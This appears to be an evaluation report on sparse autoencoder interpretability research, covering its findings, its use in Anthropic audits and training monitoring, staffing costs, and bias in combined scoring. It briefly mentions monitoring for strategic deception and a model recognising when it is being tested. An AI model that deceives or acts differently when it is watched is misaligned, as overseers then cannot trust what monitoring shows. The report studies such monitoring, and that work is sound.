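Researchers learned a lot from this agenda, including where it fails. They can now split the activity of large models into features, many of which people can name and some of which affect the models' behavior. They also learned that a good reconstruction doesn't mean an SAE has found the right features, and that linear probes are better than SAEs for detecting a known kind of harmful request. The negative results should save other groups from repeating the same experiments.

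Anthropic has used SAEs in at least one pre-release audit and to monitor the training of a later model. Because Anthropic helped develop the method, these examples don't show that a company without its own SAE researchers would find SAEs worth using. Google DeepMind kept SAEs as one tool among several.

Nobody has shown that SAEs reduced the risk of serious harm. Anthropic's fixes probably made its models somewhat better behaved, but it might have made the same fixes without SAEs. SAEs could also increase risk by giving false reassurance. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training, but warned that this didn't rule out strategic deception. A funder shouldn't pay for more SAE research on the grounds that it has already made AI safer. It could reasonably pay for audits in which people search for the same hidden faults with SAEs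 and with cheaper tools.

### Staff time

A full version of this assessment would take about 90 working days, and a two-week version would have to leave out most of the checking. These estimates assume eight-hour days, 2.5 hours per document, and one day to prepare, hold and write up each interview.

| Task | Full version | Days | Two-week version | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and chain | Based on early papers and plans | 5 | Based on two or three papers | 1 |
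| Reading | 80 documents | 25 | 20 documents | 6 |
| Interviews | 25 people | 25 | None | 0 |
| Repeating one key experiment | With public SAEs | 10 | None | 0 |
| Second assessor | Weighs the evidence separately | 10 | None | 0 |
| Writing | Includes corrections from researchers | 15 | Short report | 3 |
| **Total** | | **90** | | **10** |

At $800 a day, the full 90-day version costs $72,000 and the short 10-day version costs $8,000. Ninety days is modest compared with the forestry evaluation, whose interviews and documents alone would have taken about 106 days at the same speed.

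The two-week version would probably reach similar conclusions about what researchers learned and whether Anthropic uses SAEs, because most of that evidence is public. It would miss uses that no company has published and failed projects that nobody wrote up. It also couldn't establish whether Anthropic would have caught the training problems without SAEs, because that requires interviews and internal records. If a funder's decision depends on this question, the assessor should drop some of the reading to interview five people at Anthropic.

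### How a combined assessment misleads

If a panel scored the six claims in the table 9, 2, 4, 10, 5 and 0 out of 10, the average would be 5, the same as for an agenda that scored 5 on every claim. But that agenda would have some evidence that it reduced harm, while SAEs have none. Adoption can't make up for missing evidence of reduced harm, so the assessor should report the claims separately.

An assessor can count the same evidence more than once when several sources rely on it. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind project and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and DeepMind's team cites the paper as a reason for its decision. The two sets of experiments are separate, but the decision isn't a third result. The favorable evidence has the same problem. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's findings on that model, and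 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relies on Anthropic's findings on the later model. Neither organization repeated the experiments. If an assessor counted Anthropic's statement about its training fixes three times, through three publications, the likelihood ratio would grow from 2 to 8, and the probability would rise from 30% to 77% instead of 46%.

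Choosing the chain of claims after seeing the results can bias the assessment. An assessor who knows that Anthropic uses SAEs for monitoring could leave out the claim that features match the model's concepts, which would make the agenda look more successful. An assessor who kept only the early hope of a complete and accurate breakdown of the model's activity would call the agenda a failure. Nanda describes that hope as one of the original aims, while Marks says he always treated SAEs as a rough way to group the model's activity. Both may be describing their own expectations correctly, so the assessor should take the chain from papers and grant proposals written before the results, and list any later aim separately with its date.
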